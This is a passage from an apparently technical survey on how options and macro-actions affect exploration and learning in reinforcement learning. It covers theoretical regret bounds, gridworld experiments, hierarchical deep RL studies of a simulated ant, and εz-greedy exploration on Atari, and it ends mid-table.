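Li and colleagues also describe problems in which no set of macro-actions can help exploration. Every sequence of primitive actions solves exactly one starting state, and all solutions to a given starting state have the same length. Among starting states with solutions of the same length, importance is proportional to the number of solutions. The locks fit this description. If a designer increases the number of actions from A to B by adding macro-actions, the exploration difficulty rises by at least

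(A/B)(1 − A/B)

With two primitive actions and one macro-action, that is 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9.

The guaranteed increase comes from overshooting, since in the theorem a macro-action that runs past the goal does not count as reaching it. Once RR is available, the agent sometimes starts an RR on the fourth step and finishes it on the fifth, so no choice ends on the fourth. The probability that a choice ends exactly on step 1, 2, 3 or 4 is 2/3, 7/9, 20/27 or 61/81, respectively. The proof shows that this probability never exceeds 1 − A/B + (A/B)², here 7/9, so at every length the agent wastes at least 2/9 of its attempts.

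In the four-step locks, the actual increase is 0.76, of which 0.28 comes from overshooting and 0.48 from the unequal probabilities. In their experiments, Li and colleagues use the more common rule that an agent succeeds if it reaches the goal partway through an extended action. Under that rule, adding the macro-actions LL, LR, RL and RR leaves each lock as easy to open as before, but no set of macro-actions can make the locks easier on average.

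Another theorem drops the requirement that every sequence solves some starting state. It applies when the importance of each starting state almost exactly matches the probability that a random sequence solves it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which is zero when they are identical, can be at most δ²/(8(A + 1)²), or about 0.00014 with two actions and δ = 0.1. The theorem also assumes that no sequence solves two starting states and that a starting state with a one-step solution has only one-step solutions.

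Few practical tasks meet these strict conditions. Recipes and routes through buildings contain repeated pieces, and designers usually care about some goals much more than others. The theorems still show that a designer who expects macro-actions to help exploration is assuming something about which solutions the agent will need.

### Tests on four puzzles

Li and colleagues tested their measures on four environments:

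- a 4 × 12 grid in which the agent has to walk along a cliff from the bottom left corner to the bottom right;
- a 10 × 10 grid in which it has to pick up two specified objects in order;
- the 8-puzzle, a 3 × 3 board of sliding tiles;
- the 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube.

The experiments used 32 action sets in each environment. One had only the primitive actions. A compression method called LEMMA produced another, and five were variations on its suggestions. The other 25 contained random macro-actions. For the cube, LEMMA recommended no macro-actions, so the experiments used its three highest-scoring candidates instead.

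They trained four algorithms with each set: Q-learning, a version of value iteration (which updates a state's value from all its possible next states), REINFORCE (which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly) and a deep Q-network (Q-learning with a neural network in place of a table). The correlation between the number of steps an algorithm needed and a weighted combination of the two difficulty measures ranged from 0.403, for Q-learning on the 8-puzzle, to 0.953, for Q-learning on the cliff grid.

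Two choices in the analysis favour the measures. Li and colleagues chose the weight between exploration and learning difficulty that gave the highest correlation. They also left out runs that had not converged after 100 million steps, which removed some of the cases where learning went worst. The correlations therefore show that the measures can account for much of the variation among action sets that allowed learning, but they don't show how well the measures would predict results in a new environment.

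The cliff grid gave the most direct evidence that macro-actions can lead an agent away from its goal. When Li and colleagues chose the directions in random macro-actions uniformly, several sets of macro-actions made the exploring agent drift left or down, and it almost never reached the goal. They therefore generated the sets with a bias towards moves in the goal's direction. Even then, the number of steps the agents needed varied by a factor of about ten million.

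In each environment, they also compared the best of the 31 sets of macro-actions with the primitive actions alone. The more compressible the solutions were, the more the best set helped. They repeated the comparison with options that respond to the state, which a method called LOVE learned for each environment:

| Environment | Incompressibility | Steps needed with options, relative to steps without |
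|---|---|---|
| Cliff grid | 0.000 | 0.000007 |
| Grid with objects | 0.148 | 0.00023 |
| 8-puzzle | 0.516 | 0.64 |
| 2×2×2 cube | 0.807 | 0.73 |

The results for the two grids differ greatly from those for the two puzzles, but the puzzle results, with standard errors of 0.19 and 0.17, are too close to rank. The comparison also cannot show harm from options, because Li and colleagues set the ratio to 1 whenever options failed to reduce the number of steps.

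### Regret for an agent that explores systematically

The measures so far describe agents that explore at random. An agent can also track its uncertainty and explore deliberately to reduce it. Under the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty, it assumes that anything it has rarely tried is as good as its experience allows. It then either collects a high reward or learns that the assumption was wrong. Starting Q-learning with estimates that are too high is a simple form of this idea.

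Fruit and Lazaric (2017), in *Exploration-Exploitation in MDPs with Options*, analysed an agent with a fixed set of options. For every state and option, the agent estimates the reward, the duration and the probabilities of where the option will end, each with a margin of error that shrinks with experience. It picks the model within those margins whose best policy earns the highest average reward, and follows that policy. It computes a new policy once it has doubled its experience of some state-option pair.

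These proofs measure an agent's performance by regret, the difference between the total reward the best policy would have collected on average and the total the agent actually collected over the same time. Regret includes all the reward the agent loses while it explores. If the best policy averages 0.5 per step and the agent has collected 300 after 1,000 steps, its regret is 200.

With options, the regret splits into two parts. If ρ is the best average reward per step with primitive actions and ρ′ the best with the options, then after T steps

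regret = regret against the best policy over options + T(ρ − ρ′)

The second part is the reward lost by excluding better policies. If ρ is 0.5 and ρ′ is 0.45, the agent loses another 50 for every 1,000 steps, however well it learns. The upper bound on the first part grows roughly with the square root of the number of decisions, so over a long enough run even a small difference between ρ and ρ′ makes the second part larger. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) uses the same equation to argue for a richer set of options, because although options usually speed up learning by reducing the number of decisions, a small set may not be expressive enough.

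For options with a maximum duration M and rewards of at most 1 per step, Fruit and Lazaric prove that the first part is at most of the order

(D′√S′ + M) √(S′ O n)

apart from logarithmic factors. The corresponding bound for primitive actions is D S √(A T). The symbols have the following meanings:

- n is the number of decisions and T the number of time steps. Long options make n much smaller than T.
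- S is the number of states, and S′ is the number in which options can start or end. Options that end only at doorways make S′ small.
- O is the number of options and A the number of primitive actions. A large set of options raises the bound.
- D and D′ are the diameters with primitive actions and with options. The diameter is the expected time the agent needs to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect, using the best policy for that trip. Options can increase it because the agent may overshoot and have to come back.

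The maximum duration M appears only in the bound for options. It is added to the diameter term rather than multiplied by it, so uncertainty about how long options last adds relatively little to the bound.

Fruit and Lazaric also prove a lower bound. For any learning algorithm, some problems with options have expected regret of at least the order (√D′ + √(M − m)) √(S′ O n), plus the regret from excluded policies, where m is the minimum duration. Better exploration cannot remove the dependence on the diameter in these problems.

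### When options provably help

To compare the two upper bounds, Fruit and Lazaric assume that the options allow an optimal policy, that there are no more options than primitive actions, and that every option has a maximum duration. Under these conditions, options can help even if they make some trips longer. If they multiply the diameter by c and the maximum duration is at most D√S, it is enough for every option to last at least (1 + c)² steps on average. For options that double the diameter, an average of nine steps is enough.

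This compares upper bounds, and the true regrets could compare differently. Fruit and Lazaric argue that the comparison is still informative because they derived both bounds by similar methods, so both are probably loose to a similar degree. The requirement that options have a maximum duration is a bigger limitation. If an option can return to the same state before it ends, as when a robot slips and tries again, its duration has no upper limit. The bound for options then eventually becomes worse than the bound for primitive actions. Fruit and Lazaric leave open whether this is a real weakness of options or a limitation of the proof.

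One example where options help is a square grid with d cells on each side. The agent earns a reward when it leaves a target cell, then restarts in a random cell. Four options replace the four moves. Each carries the agent in one direction for between 1 and k steps, with every length equally likely unless a wall is in the way. The number of states, the number of choices and the best average reward stay the same. The diameter grows by at most k(k + 1), while the agent makes a decision only about every (k + 1)/2 steps.

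On a 100 × 100 grid, ignoring the shorter options near walls, their formula gives a ratio between the two bounds of about 0.64 for k = 7, 0.96 for k = 20 and 1.45 for k = 30. A ratio below 1 favours the options. The actual regret in their experiments followed the same pattern, first falling as k grew and then rising until it was higher than with primitive actions. The best k was larger on larger grids.

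A small change, making every option move exactly k steps, removes the benefit. Fruit and Lazaric note that the agent can still achieve the optimal average reward, but it may be able to reach the next cell only by going to the target and relying on a lucky restart. The diameter can then grow by a factor of 1 + k², which is 17 for k = 4, and no value of k meets their condition. These options still allow an optimal policy, but they make it much harder to collect the experience needed to find it.

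The options of varying length avoid this because any of them may stop after one step, so the agent can reach individual cells almost as easily as before. Other researchers build options specifically to help an agent reach the whole state space.

### Episodes of fixed length

Fruit and Lazaric consider an agent that acts indefinitely. Drappo, Metelli and Restelli (2023), in *An Option-Dependent Analysis of Regret Minimization Algorithms in Finite-Horizon Semi-Markov Decision Processes*, adapted that approach to episodes of H steps, where the advantage of longer options is easier to see. If every option lasts exactly t steps, the agent makes H/t decisions per episode, and after K episodes the largest term in the regret bound is proportional to H²S√(OK)/t. If there are as many options as primitive actions and each option lasts ten steps, this term is a tenth of what it is with primitive actions.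 The options may still be unable to produce the best policy, which would add the same loss from excluding it as before.

Drappo, Restelli and Metelli (2024) obtained a tighter bound with a different optimistic algorithm in *A Provably Efficient Option-Based Algorithm for both High-Level and Low-Level Learning*. If the agent chooses d options per episode on average, its regret against the best policy over options is at most of the order H√(SOKd), again without logarithmic factors. With primitive actions, the bound is H√(SAKH), so using options multiplies it by √(Od/(AH)). If episodes last 100 steps, options last 10 and there are as many options as primitive actions, this factor is about 0.32. With ten times as many options as primitive actions, the factor is 1, so options no longer lower the bound.

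Augmenting the primitive actions with options can increase the bound. Suppose a designer keeps four primitive actions and adds four options. Then O is 8, and d depends on which of the eight the agent chooses. If it mostly uses primitive actions, d stays close to H and the factor approaches √2. The options reduce the bound only if the agent uses them often enough to halve its number of decisions.

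The bound also takes this simple form only once K is at least H⁴S³Od, because another term dominates before then. With 100 states, four options and ten decisions in an episode of 100 steps, that is 4 × 10¹⁵ episodes. The result describes how regret eventually scales, so a designer cannot use it to predict regret in a training run of ordinary length.

### What the proofs assume about the options

All these regret bounds apply to an agent that is given its options. If the agent also has to learn the options' internal policies, that learning adds to its regret. In 2023, Drappo and colleagues first examined a simple schedule in which the agent learns each option separately and then learns to choose among them. The regret bound for this schedule grows as K^(2/3), compared with √K for an agent that uses only primitive actions. With 64 times as many episodes, the bound for the schedule grows 16-fold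 and the bound for primitive actions grows eightfold, so learning the options first can give the better bound only up to a certain number of episodes.

Their 2024 method avoids this growth by alternating. The agent improves its policy over options while the internal policies stay fixed, then improves the internal policies while the policy over options stays fixed, and doubles the length of these phases each time. If an option lasts at most a fraction x of an episode, Drappo and colleagues show that the ratio to the best possible bound for primitive actions is at most

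C₁ √(Od/(AH)) + C₂ √(Ox³)

With four options, four primitive actions, x = 0.1 and d/H = 0.1, the square roots add up to about 0.38. The agent could then learn faster with options even though it starts without any internal policies.

This calculation sets C₁ and C₂ to 1. These coefficients measure how much each phase can hinder learning in the other, for example when a poor policy over options rarely visits the states where an internal policy needs training. Drappo and colleagues note that the coefficients grow in inverse proportion to the smallest probability with which any policy visits a state at a given step. If that probability is 0.01, a coefficient could be on the order of 100, which would outweigh the advantage many times over. They call the need for these coefficients one of their method's main limitations and don't know whether a better analysis could remove them.

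The proof also assumes that the best internal policy for an option's own part of the problem is part of a best policy for the whole problem. Driving a taxi from one point to another satisfies this assumption, because the best route doesn't change when the trip is part of a longer job. The assumption fails in the room with two doors, where the nearest door is not on the shortest route to the goal.

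The designer must also supply the initiation sets and termination functions, which determine how often and in which states the agent chooses. The proofs therefore don't address how to find a good set of options.

A designer might try to avoid making assumptions by providing an option for every possible course of action. *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an estimate of the cost for an agent that has to learn to reach different goals. The number of samples it needs to come within a fixed error of the best return is proportional to

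S G O / (1 − γⁿ)³ + S O A n³

where G is the number of goals and n the average number of steps between decisions. The first term is for choosing among options and the second is for learning their internal policies. *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the effective number of states can also shrink, because the higher policy can ignore details that matter only to the lower one, and vice versa.

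With γ = 0.99, four primitive actions, one goal and constants omitted, an agent using primitive actions needs 4/0.01³, or 4 million, samples per state. With four ten-step options, the formula gives about 20,600. But if the agent needs a separate option for each possible ten-step sequence, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, options, and the first term alone rises to 1.2 billion, 300 times the figure for primitive actions. The saving therefore comes from having few options, which help only if they suit the task.

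## Gridworld experiments on when options help or harm exploration

The same options can speed up learning on one task and slow it down on another in the same world. McGovern and colleagues showed this on their empty grid, with the options that ran straight to the walls. With the goal in the top row, an agent with these options learned faster than one with only the one-step moves and used fewer steps in total to find the shortest path, but it learned more slowly when the goal was in the centre.

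The difference comes from where the options end. On an empty grid, every option that misses the goal ends at an edge, and two options at right angles put the agent in a corner. From a corner, every option runs along an edge to another corner. The agent must make several one-step moves to line up with a central goal, and any option it picks before then may carry it back to a corner. A goal in the top row is much easier to find, because one option takes the agent to that row and another moves it along.

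McGovern and colleagues also generated random grids with obstacles, placing the start in the lower left and the goal in the upper right. Here each option ran for five squares or until something blocked it. Agents with these options learned faster on average and needed far less experience. Only two grids caused trouble, both because a single narrow path led through the obstacles and the options alone could not bring the agent close to the goal.

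### How much of the gain comes from exploration

McGovern and colleagues thought that options helped learning more than exploration, based partly on how often an agent crossed a goal in the top row during random walks. The agent crossed it more often with options than without. The difference was statistically significant, but they judged it too small to explain how much faster the agent with options learned in the first task.

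They argued that the rest of the gain came from value propagation, the spread of information about the goal from one state's estimate to another's. Their test with two learners on the same random walk supports this. Even after many more visits to the goal, the learner that updated only one-step moves had no basis for choosing an action in the start state. They found the same pattern on larger grids. The options in these experiments respond to the state, so the tightest limits that Li and colleagues proved for fixed action sequences do not apply to them.

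McGovern and Sutton (1998), in *Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, separately measured how macro-actions affect exploration and value propagation, using gridworlds and a simulated robot environment. Both effects were significant, and the effect on value propagation was again larger. A later comparison in deep reinforcement learning found a larger role for exploration.

McGovern and Sutton also compared options to eligibility traces, another way to spread value estimates quickly. An agent with eligibility traces keeps a fading record of its recent states and actions, and each new reward changes the estimates for all of them. In the gridworld, the whole value function became correct sooner with traces than with options without traces, but the agent with options learned the optimal policy sooner. An agent can act optimally while many of its estimates are still wrong, as long as the best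 action in each state has the highest estimate.

McGovern, Precup and colleagues (1998), in *Hierarchical Optimal Control of MDPs*, show how options affect exploration outside a grid, using a robot task. A circular robot with momentum searches for food in two rooms joined by a door, using five simulated sonars to sense the distance to the walls. One option turns the robot towards the door, and the other drives it forward until it meets a wall. Neither option alone takes the robot through the door, but turning towards the door and then driving forward does. In 100,000 random steps, the robot crossed between the rooms more often with the options than without them, and it also travelled at high speed more often. The evidence that the options also helped the robot learn to forage was preliminary.

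### The four-room world

In these studies, options changed several things about learning at once. Jong, Hester and Stone (2008), in *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, tried to isolate the changes. They used the four-room grid of Sutton and colleagues, which has 104 cells, including the four doorways that connect the rooms. The agent starts at a random cell in the upper left room and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal near the lower right corner and 0 everywhere else. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and to each side with probability 0.1. A move into a wall leaves the agent where it is.

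Each doorway has one option, which the agent can start from any cell except that doorway. Together with the four moves, this gives the agent eight actions in almost every cell. It chooses at random among all of them with probability ε = 0.1. The step size is 0.3, the discount factor is 0.9, and all estimates start at 0 in every experiment but one. The agent may interrupt its options.

Jong and colleagues averaged every learning curve over 50 runs. Because they controlled the whole gridworld, they could change only when or where the options became available, so a difference between two curves had a known cause. This is harder to do in a large task where each run takes a lot of computation.

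### Replaying experience without options

Much of the earlier research on finding options automatically followed the same procedure. The agent learned for a while without options, chose some states as subgoals, and then learned how to reach them using experience replay, which applies the learning update again to stored past steps. The agent then added the resulting options to its action set and learned faster than plain Q-learning.

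Jong and colleagues suspected that the replay itself could explain the improvement. They trained three agents with plain Q-learning for 20 episodes. The first agent then continued unchanged. The second received the four doorways as subgoals, learned an option for each by experience replay, and added these options to its available actions. The third received no options but replayed all its stored experience four times, which gave it as many updates as the second agent had used to learn its four options.

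Both agents that used replay improved markedly over plain Q-learning, by the same amount. Plain Q-learning uses each step once, so on a ten-step route the first success changes only the estimate for the last step. The replay agent went through its stored steps from most recent to oldest. With the step size and discount factor used here, a single backward pass sets the last three estimates on such a route to 0.3, 0.081 and about 0.022, and the earlier steps receive smaller positive values, which gives the agent a direction to follow along the whole route.

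McGovern and Barto had already found that replaying only the states near a subgoal helped as much as learning an option for that subgoal. Replaying everything with the same number of updates did worse, but Jong and colleagues argued that this favors subgoals only if the agent has too little computing time to replay the rest. Most studies instead measured how much experience an agent needed. Jong and colleagues concluded that many experiments meant to show the value of subgoal discovery may have shown only the value of replay.

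In their talk on the paper, Jong and colleagues suggested that Q-learning may be a poor baseline for studying options. It uses each step of experience only once, so its results reflect both how well an agent collects experience and how thoroughly it uses that experience. The replay test only partly separates the two. All three agents explored the same way for the first 20 episodes, so the test provides little evidence about how options affect early exploration.

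### Doorway options from the first episode

To examine early exploration, Jong and colleagues gave an agent the four options, complete and correct, from the start, along with all four moves. The agent learned more slowly than plain Q-learning and did worst of the four agents compared.

The harm arises before the agent first finds the goal. All its value estimates are still 0, so it chooses actions at random. About half of its choices are options, and each option takes it to a doorway at least five steps from the goal. The agent has to get from a doorway to the goal by one-step moves alone, because picking an option on the way undoes its progress. Being able to interrupt options does not help at this stage, because no other action has a higher estimated value than the option in progress.

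A corridor makes the size of the effect easier to calculate. Suppose the goal is five cells from a doorway, each move succeeds, and a move backwards at the doorway has no effect. An agent that picks forwards and backwards with equal probability needs 30 choices on average to get from the doorway to the goal. Now add an option that returns the agent to the doorway from any other cell, and let the agent pick it half the time. If t(i) is the average number of choices it needs to reach cell i from the doorway, then t(0) = 0, t(1) = 2 and

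t(i + 1) = 4t(i) − t(i − 1) + 4

This gives 722 choices for a goal five cells away. For a goal ten cells away, the agent needs 110 choices without the option and about 524,000 with it. With the option, each extra cell multiplies the number of choices by nearly four, which is why Jong and colleagues describe reaching the goal as exponentially less likely the farther it is from the doorways.

In the four rooms, the doorway options also help by carrying the agent quickly out of the room where it starts, but this benefit was smaller than the loss in the last room. The grid has only 104 cells, so an agent making random one-step moves finds the goal often enough to learn from it. In a larger world, where the route from start to goal led through dozens of rooms, such an agent might almost never arrive, and options that crossed rooms quickly could help more than they hurt.

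Jong and colleagues also tried giving the agent only the four subgoals and letting it learn how to reach them while it learned the main task. This agent also did much worse than plain Q-learning. They found that the harm came from exploration, not from the options' changing internal policies. In their talk, they reported that subgoals could worsen early performance and that correct options could worsen it severely. That fits the explanation above, because an option that reliably reaches a doorway also takes the agent away from the goal.

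### Adding options later or in fewer places

Jong and colleagues found two ways to restrict the same options so that they helped learning instead of harming it. The first was to withhold the options for the first 20 episodes. The agent matched plain Q-learning during those episodes, then improved rapidly to the optimal policy. The second was to make the options available from the start, except in the room containing the goal. This agent also learned faster than plain Q-learning.

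The delay helps because the agent already has useful estimates when the options are added. Ignoring the chance of slipping, a cell three steps from the goal is worth 0.9², or 0.81, once the estimates are accurate. A doorway five steps from the goal is worth about 0.66. For an agent three steps from the goal and two from the doorway, going back is worth 0.9² × 0.66, or about 0.53, so the agent prefers to continue. It still picks options at random when it explores, but with ε at 0.1 and half the actions being options, that happens in about one decision in 20 instead of one in two.

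When the options are barred from the goal room, the agent can still use them to get through the other rooms, but no option can take it out of the goal room once it enters.

Both remedies have drawbacks. Delayed options cannot help in the early episodes, when finding the goal is hardest, and in the talk Jong and colleagues called the method "somewhat brittle". Restricting the initiation sets requires the designer to know which room the goal is in. Methods that find options automatically often impose similar limits without treating them as remedies. They add options partway through learning and let each one start only in states the agent visited shortly before it reached the subgoal. Tests of those methods may therefore have missed the harm the same options would have caused if they had been available everywhere from the start.

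### Optimistic starting values

Because the harm comes from random wandering, Jong and colleagues next had the agent explore optimistically by starting every value estimate at an upper bound on the true value. An agent that keeps returning to a doorway soon lowers its estimate for the option that took it there, so untried moves away from the doorway look better.

One experiment compared three agents with these optimistic values over 200 episodes. One used plain Q-learning, one learned to reach the doorways while it learned the task, and one had perfect doorway options from the start. All three performed the same, even though the last agent also had an option that followed the best route to the goal from any cell and could have solved the task by picking it every time.

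The perfect option could not speed up learning because the agent had no information that it was perfect and still had to rule out the alternatives. Every alternative started with a high value estimate, so the agent had to try each inferior move in each cell until its estimate fell far enough. The option's first move was also available as a primitive action with the same value, so adding the option did not provide a better choice. Jong and colleagues concluded that optimism removes both the harm and the benefit of added options.

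This does not conflict with the proof that added options can slow planning when the initial value estimates are too high, because that proof is about computation, while Jong and colleagues measured steps in the environment. An agent can spend longer computing each update without needing more experience.

The result depends on the agent keeping a separate estimate for every action in every cell and having to test each one separately. Agents in larger tasks use function approximation, calculating their estimates from a formula, such as a neural network, whose parameters apply to many states. Trying an action in one state then changes the estimates in others, possibly before the agent has visited them. Results from a table for 104 cells cannot show whether options would still make no difference with function approximation.

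### Removing primitive actions

Jong and colleagues then replaced moves with the options instead of adding the options to the moves. Outside the lower right room, two agents could use only the doorway options. Inside it, one agent could use both options and moves, and the other could use only moves.

The agent that kept its options in the last room had the same trouble as before, because every option left it at least five steps from the goal. The agent that had only moves in that room learned very quickly, about as fast as the agent whose options were unavailable in the goal room. It made decisions in far fewer places, since an option left it at one of the four doorways and a move left it at one of 24 cells in or next to the last room. It no longer had to compare actions inside the other three rooms.

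The two successful agents differ in how strongly the options limit exploration. Adding options to the one-step moves makes an agent more likely to go to the doorways, but an agent with optimistic starting values would still try all the one-step moves. If options replace those moves in the first three rooms, the agent cannot try them there. Jong and colleagues therefore expected replacement to keep its advantage even with optimistic starting values, although they reported an optimistic experiment only for added options.

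Removing the moves does little harm in this task because every route from the first room to the last goes through doorways. If the goal were in the middle of another room, the agent could reach it only by chance. The advantage comes from the designer knowing that the agent has no reason to search those rooms.

To discover this for itself, an agent would have to explore the three rooms and learn that they were empty, and by then it would already have made the effort that the options were meant to save. Jong and colleagues suggested that useful options must carry knowledge from one situation to another. For example, an agent that had searched several empty rooms might learn to walk straight through the next one.

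### Doorways, windows and a shortcut

Doorway options can help from the start under slightly different conditions. Botvinick, Niv and Barto (2009), in *Hierarchically organized behavior and its neural foundations*, used a similar four-room world to relate options to human and animal behaviour. Their agent had eight deterministic moves and two pretrained options in each room, one for each door. On average over 100 runs, it learned to reach the goal faster with both moves and options than with moves alone.

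This result may differ from the harm that Jong and colleagues found because options made up half of the available actions in Jong's world but only two in ten in Botvinick's. In the corridor with the goal five cells away, picking the option a fifth of the time instead of half lowers the average wait from 722 choices to about 91. That is still worse than the 30 choices without the option, but the time saved in other rooms could more easily make up for the difference. The agents also used different learning methods, and moves in Botvinick's world never slipped, so the share of options is only one possible explanation.

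Training the options in advance also affected how quickly the agent learned. When Botvinick and colleagues added options that the agent still had to learn, it learned more slowly at first but later settled on an optimal policy sooner than it did without options. They did not expect this pattern to hold in every task.

Botvinick and colleagues then replaced the doorway subgoals with cells next to windows in the outer walls. Options that led to these cells didn't help the agent reach the goal, and it learned more slowly than it did without options. They compared this with negative transfer in people, where experience with one kind of problem makes another kind harder to solve.

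In their last example, which measured what agents had learned by the end of training, they restored the doorway options and opened a passage that created a shorter route to the goal. Agents with only one-step moves learned to use the passage. In the last 10 of 500 episodes, averaged over 100 runs, these agents took it 79 per cent of the time and needed 9.73 steps to reach the goal. Agents that also had the doorway options never used the passage in those episodes and needed 11.79 steps, about a fifth more.

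Every agent could have taken the shorter route, because each still had all its original moves. The doorway options led the agents to a good route early, and the agents stopped exploring before they learned that the passage was better. Botvinick and colleagues note that learning methods of this kind can guarantee the shortest route only if the agent learns extremely slowly and takes a very long time to shift from exploring to using what it knows. With ordinary training schedules, they found that agents with options had a marked tendency to settle for a route that was good enough.

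## Controlled comparisons in deep reinforcement learning

An agent can often find the goal in a small gridworld by moving at random. But when a legged robot's primitive actions set the torques at its joints, random actions mostly cancel out and leave it near where it started. By the late 2010s, hierarchical agents were solving simulated tasks with such robots on which agents without a hierarchy made almost no progress. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, tried to find out which part of the hierarchy was responsible. An agent that observes the full state can act optimally with primitive actions alone, so the advantage could not come from a wider choice of policies.

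### Four tasks for a simulated quadruped

All four tasks use a simulated four-legged robot called the ant. In AntMaze, it has to walk to the end of a U-shaped corridor. In AntPush, a block is in the way, and the ant has to push it to the right to reach the target. In AntBlock and AntBlockMaze, the ant has to push a small block to a target location. Each agent trained for 10 million steps, and Nachum and colleagues averaged the results over five runs with different random seeds.

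The most successful hierarchical agent was HIRO. Every ten steps, its higher policy sets a goal position relative to the robot. Its lower policy chooses the torques and earns more reward the closer the robot is to that position. Each goal works like an option that always lasts ten steps. Another hierarchical agent had five lower policies, all trained on the task's own reward, and a higher policy that chose one of them every ten steps.

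The comparison agent used the same learning algorithm, TD3, without a hierarchy. TD3 trains two neural networks to estimate action values and learns from the lower estimate, which limits overestimation. A third network learns to choose actions with high estimated values. The agent explores by adding random noise to each action. The hierarchical agents performed well on these tasks, while the comparison agent made almost no progress.

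Nachum and colleagues considered four explanations for this difference:

- Temporally extended training: the higher policy makes a tenth as many decisions, so information about rewards has fewer decisions to travel back through.
- Temporally extended exploration: each random choice lasts ten steps and carries the robot further.
- Semantic training: the value of "move two metres left" is easier to learn than the value of a set of torques.
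- Semantic exploration: random goal positions send the robot to different places, while random torques make it twitch.

### Separating training from data collection

In HIRO, a single parameter sets both how often the higher-level policy picks a new goal and how many steps each of its training examples spans. Nachum and colleagues replaced it with two parameters and varied them separately.

Training on examples that spanned several steps instead of one was crucial in AntMaze and AntPush, but lengthening the examples further brought no consistent benefit. During data collection, longer-lasting goals tended to help in every task except AntMaze, where they made no difference. Even an agent that picked a new goal at every step often made noticeable progress, while the agent without a hierarchy did not. The duration of the extended actions could therefore explain only part of the gap between the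 hierarchical and non-hierarchical agents.

The next experiment tested whether the higher policy's actions were easier to learn about than torques. Alongside the hierarchical agent, Nachum and colleagues trained a "shadow" agent that had no hierarchy and chose torques directly. The shadow agent took 30 per cent of its training data from the hierarchical agent's experience and 70 per cent from its own. It should do about as well as the hierarchical agent if the hierarchy mainly helped by finding useful experience, but fall behind if goals were much easier to learn about than torques.

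The shadow agent matched the hierarchical agent on three tasks and did slightly worse on AntMaze, provided it learned from multi-step returns. Three-step returns worked best. A three-step return adds the next three rewards to an estimate of the value that follows. The update has the same form as the one for an option that lasts three steps, but the agent uses it to correct the estimate for the first primitive action. Multi-step returns alone were not enough, since the comparison agent still failed when Nachum and colleagues gave it these returns without the hierarchical agent's experience.

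The shadow test does not show why the hierarchical agent's experience was so useful. That agent improved as it trained, so its data included more and more examples of a robot solving the task. If temporally extended or semantic training had helped it improve, the shadow agent would have benefited indirectly through that data. Ruling this out requires useful experience from an agent without a hierarchy.

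### Exploration without a hierarchy

Nachum and colleagues built two such agents. One, Explore & Exploit, combines two policies that choose torques directly. One policy learns to earn the task's reward and the other to reach target positions. These positions come from a random process in which each value tends to stay near the last, rather than from a higher policy. At fixed intervals, the agent picks the reward-seeking policy with probability 0.8 or the position-reaching one with probability 0.2, and follows it until the next choice. Both policies learn from all of the agent's experience.

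Switching Ensemble has five policies, all trained to maximise the task's reward. At fixed intervals, the agent picks one at random. The policies learn from shared experience but choose different actions, so switching between them produces varied behaviour that stays consistent for several steps at a time.

Explore & Exploit performed about as well as the hierarchical agent on every task except AntBlockMaze, and Switching Ensemble did so on every task except AntPush. Each of the four tasks could therefore be solved without a hierarchy. Switching at intervals longer than one step almost always gave better results than switching at every step, often by a large margin.

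From these results, Nachum and colleagues concluded that hierarchy helped mainly through exploration, and that both the duration and the meaning of the exploratory actions mattered. They found that semantic training had a negligible effect, and that temporally extended training helped only because it introduced multi-step returns, which an agent can use without a hierarchy.

The successful agents without a hierarchy still had some of its features. They used several policies with separate neural networks, and performance fell when Nachum and colleagues merged these into one network with several outputs. HIRO also performed worse after the same change. Explore & Exploit also depended on the designers' decision to describe goals as positions, which built in the assumption that moving around was worth practising. The study covered only extended actions of fixed length and did not test whether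 skills learned on one task help with another.

### Repeating a random action

A much simpler method, εz-greedy, changes only the random part of ε-greedy exploration. Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020) describe it in *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration*. With probability 1 − ε, the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value for one step, then decides again. With probability ε, it picks an action at random, draws a random duration n, and repeats the action for n steps.

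The duration comes from a zeta distribution, in which the probability of n steps is proportional to 1/n². About 61 per cent of durations are one step, 15 per cent are two steps, 6 per cent are ten or more, and about one in 160 is at least 100. Dabney and colleagues call this distribution heavy-tailed because very long durations are rare but not negligible. They compare it to models of foraging in which animals pick a direction at random and occasionally follow it for a very long distance.

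These repeated actions are options, but the agent uses them only to collect experience. It still learns a value for each primitive action and can choose a new one at every step when it is not exploring. The learned policy therefore avoids the drawback of holding actions that Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues analysed, and any improvement must come from the experience the agent collects.

An agent that holds each action for several steps travels further because fewer of its moves cancel out. On an open grid, an agent that makes n independent random moves typically ends up √n cells from its start (the square root of the average squared distance). If it holds each direction for d steps, it makes n/d independent moves of length d, so the distance is d√(n/d), or √(nd). After 1,000 steps, that is about 32 cells with single moves and 100 cells with ten-step holds.

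εz-greedy changes the chance of going right ten times in a row even more. With four moves and purely random exploration, the chance rises from about one in a million to at least one in 63, because the agent may pick "right" with a duration of ten or more on the first draw. But a particular ten-step path that changes direction at every step becomes about 90 times less likely.

Dabney and colleagues tested several distributions of action durations on a chain of states where larger rewards lay further along and one of the two actions ended the episode. Short durations rarely took the agent far enough to reach the larger rewards. When every duration up to a very high limit was equally likely, the agent kept exploring and had little chance to use what it had learned. The zeta distribution gave the best balance, and a comparison on six Atari games showed a similar pattern.

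The method also improved learning on four small tasks with rare rewards. One was DeepSea, in which the agent falls one row per step and reaches the reward only if it moves right at every step. With 20 rows, an agent that chooses randomly between the two actions at each step succeeds about once in a million episodes, while one that repeats its random actions succeeds at least once in 64 episodes on average.

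At the same ε, εz-greedy also spends more time exploring than ordinary ε-greedy. In the 23 × 23 gridworld, where ε was 0.1, an ε-greedy agent chooses randomly on one step in ten, while the εz-greedy agent spends roughly a third of its steps on random actions. Dabney and colleagues compared how soon each agent first visited different states when ε was 1, so that both explored all the time. The agent that repeated its actions still covered the state space faster.

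### Results on Atari games

The largest test used 57 Atari games and two existing agents, R2D2 and Rainbow. Dabney and colleagues trained R2D2 for 30 billion video frames with three random seeds per game, and Rainbow for 200 million frames with five. The scores below are scaled so that random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. The human gap is the average shortfall below human level, counting games where the agent does better than a human as zero.

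| Agent | Median score | Mean score | Human gap |
|---|---|---|---|
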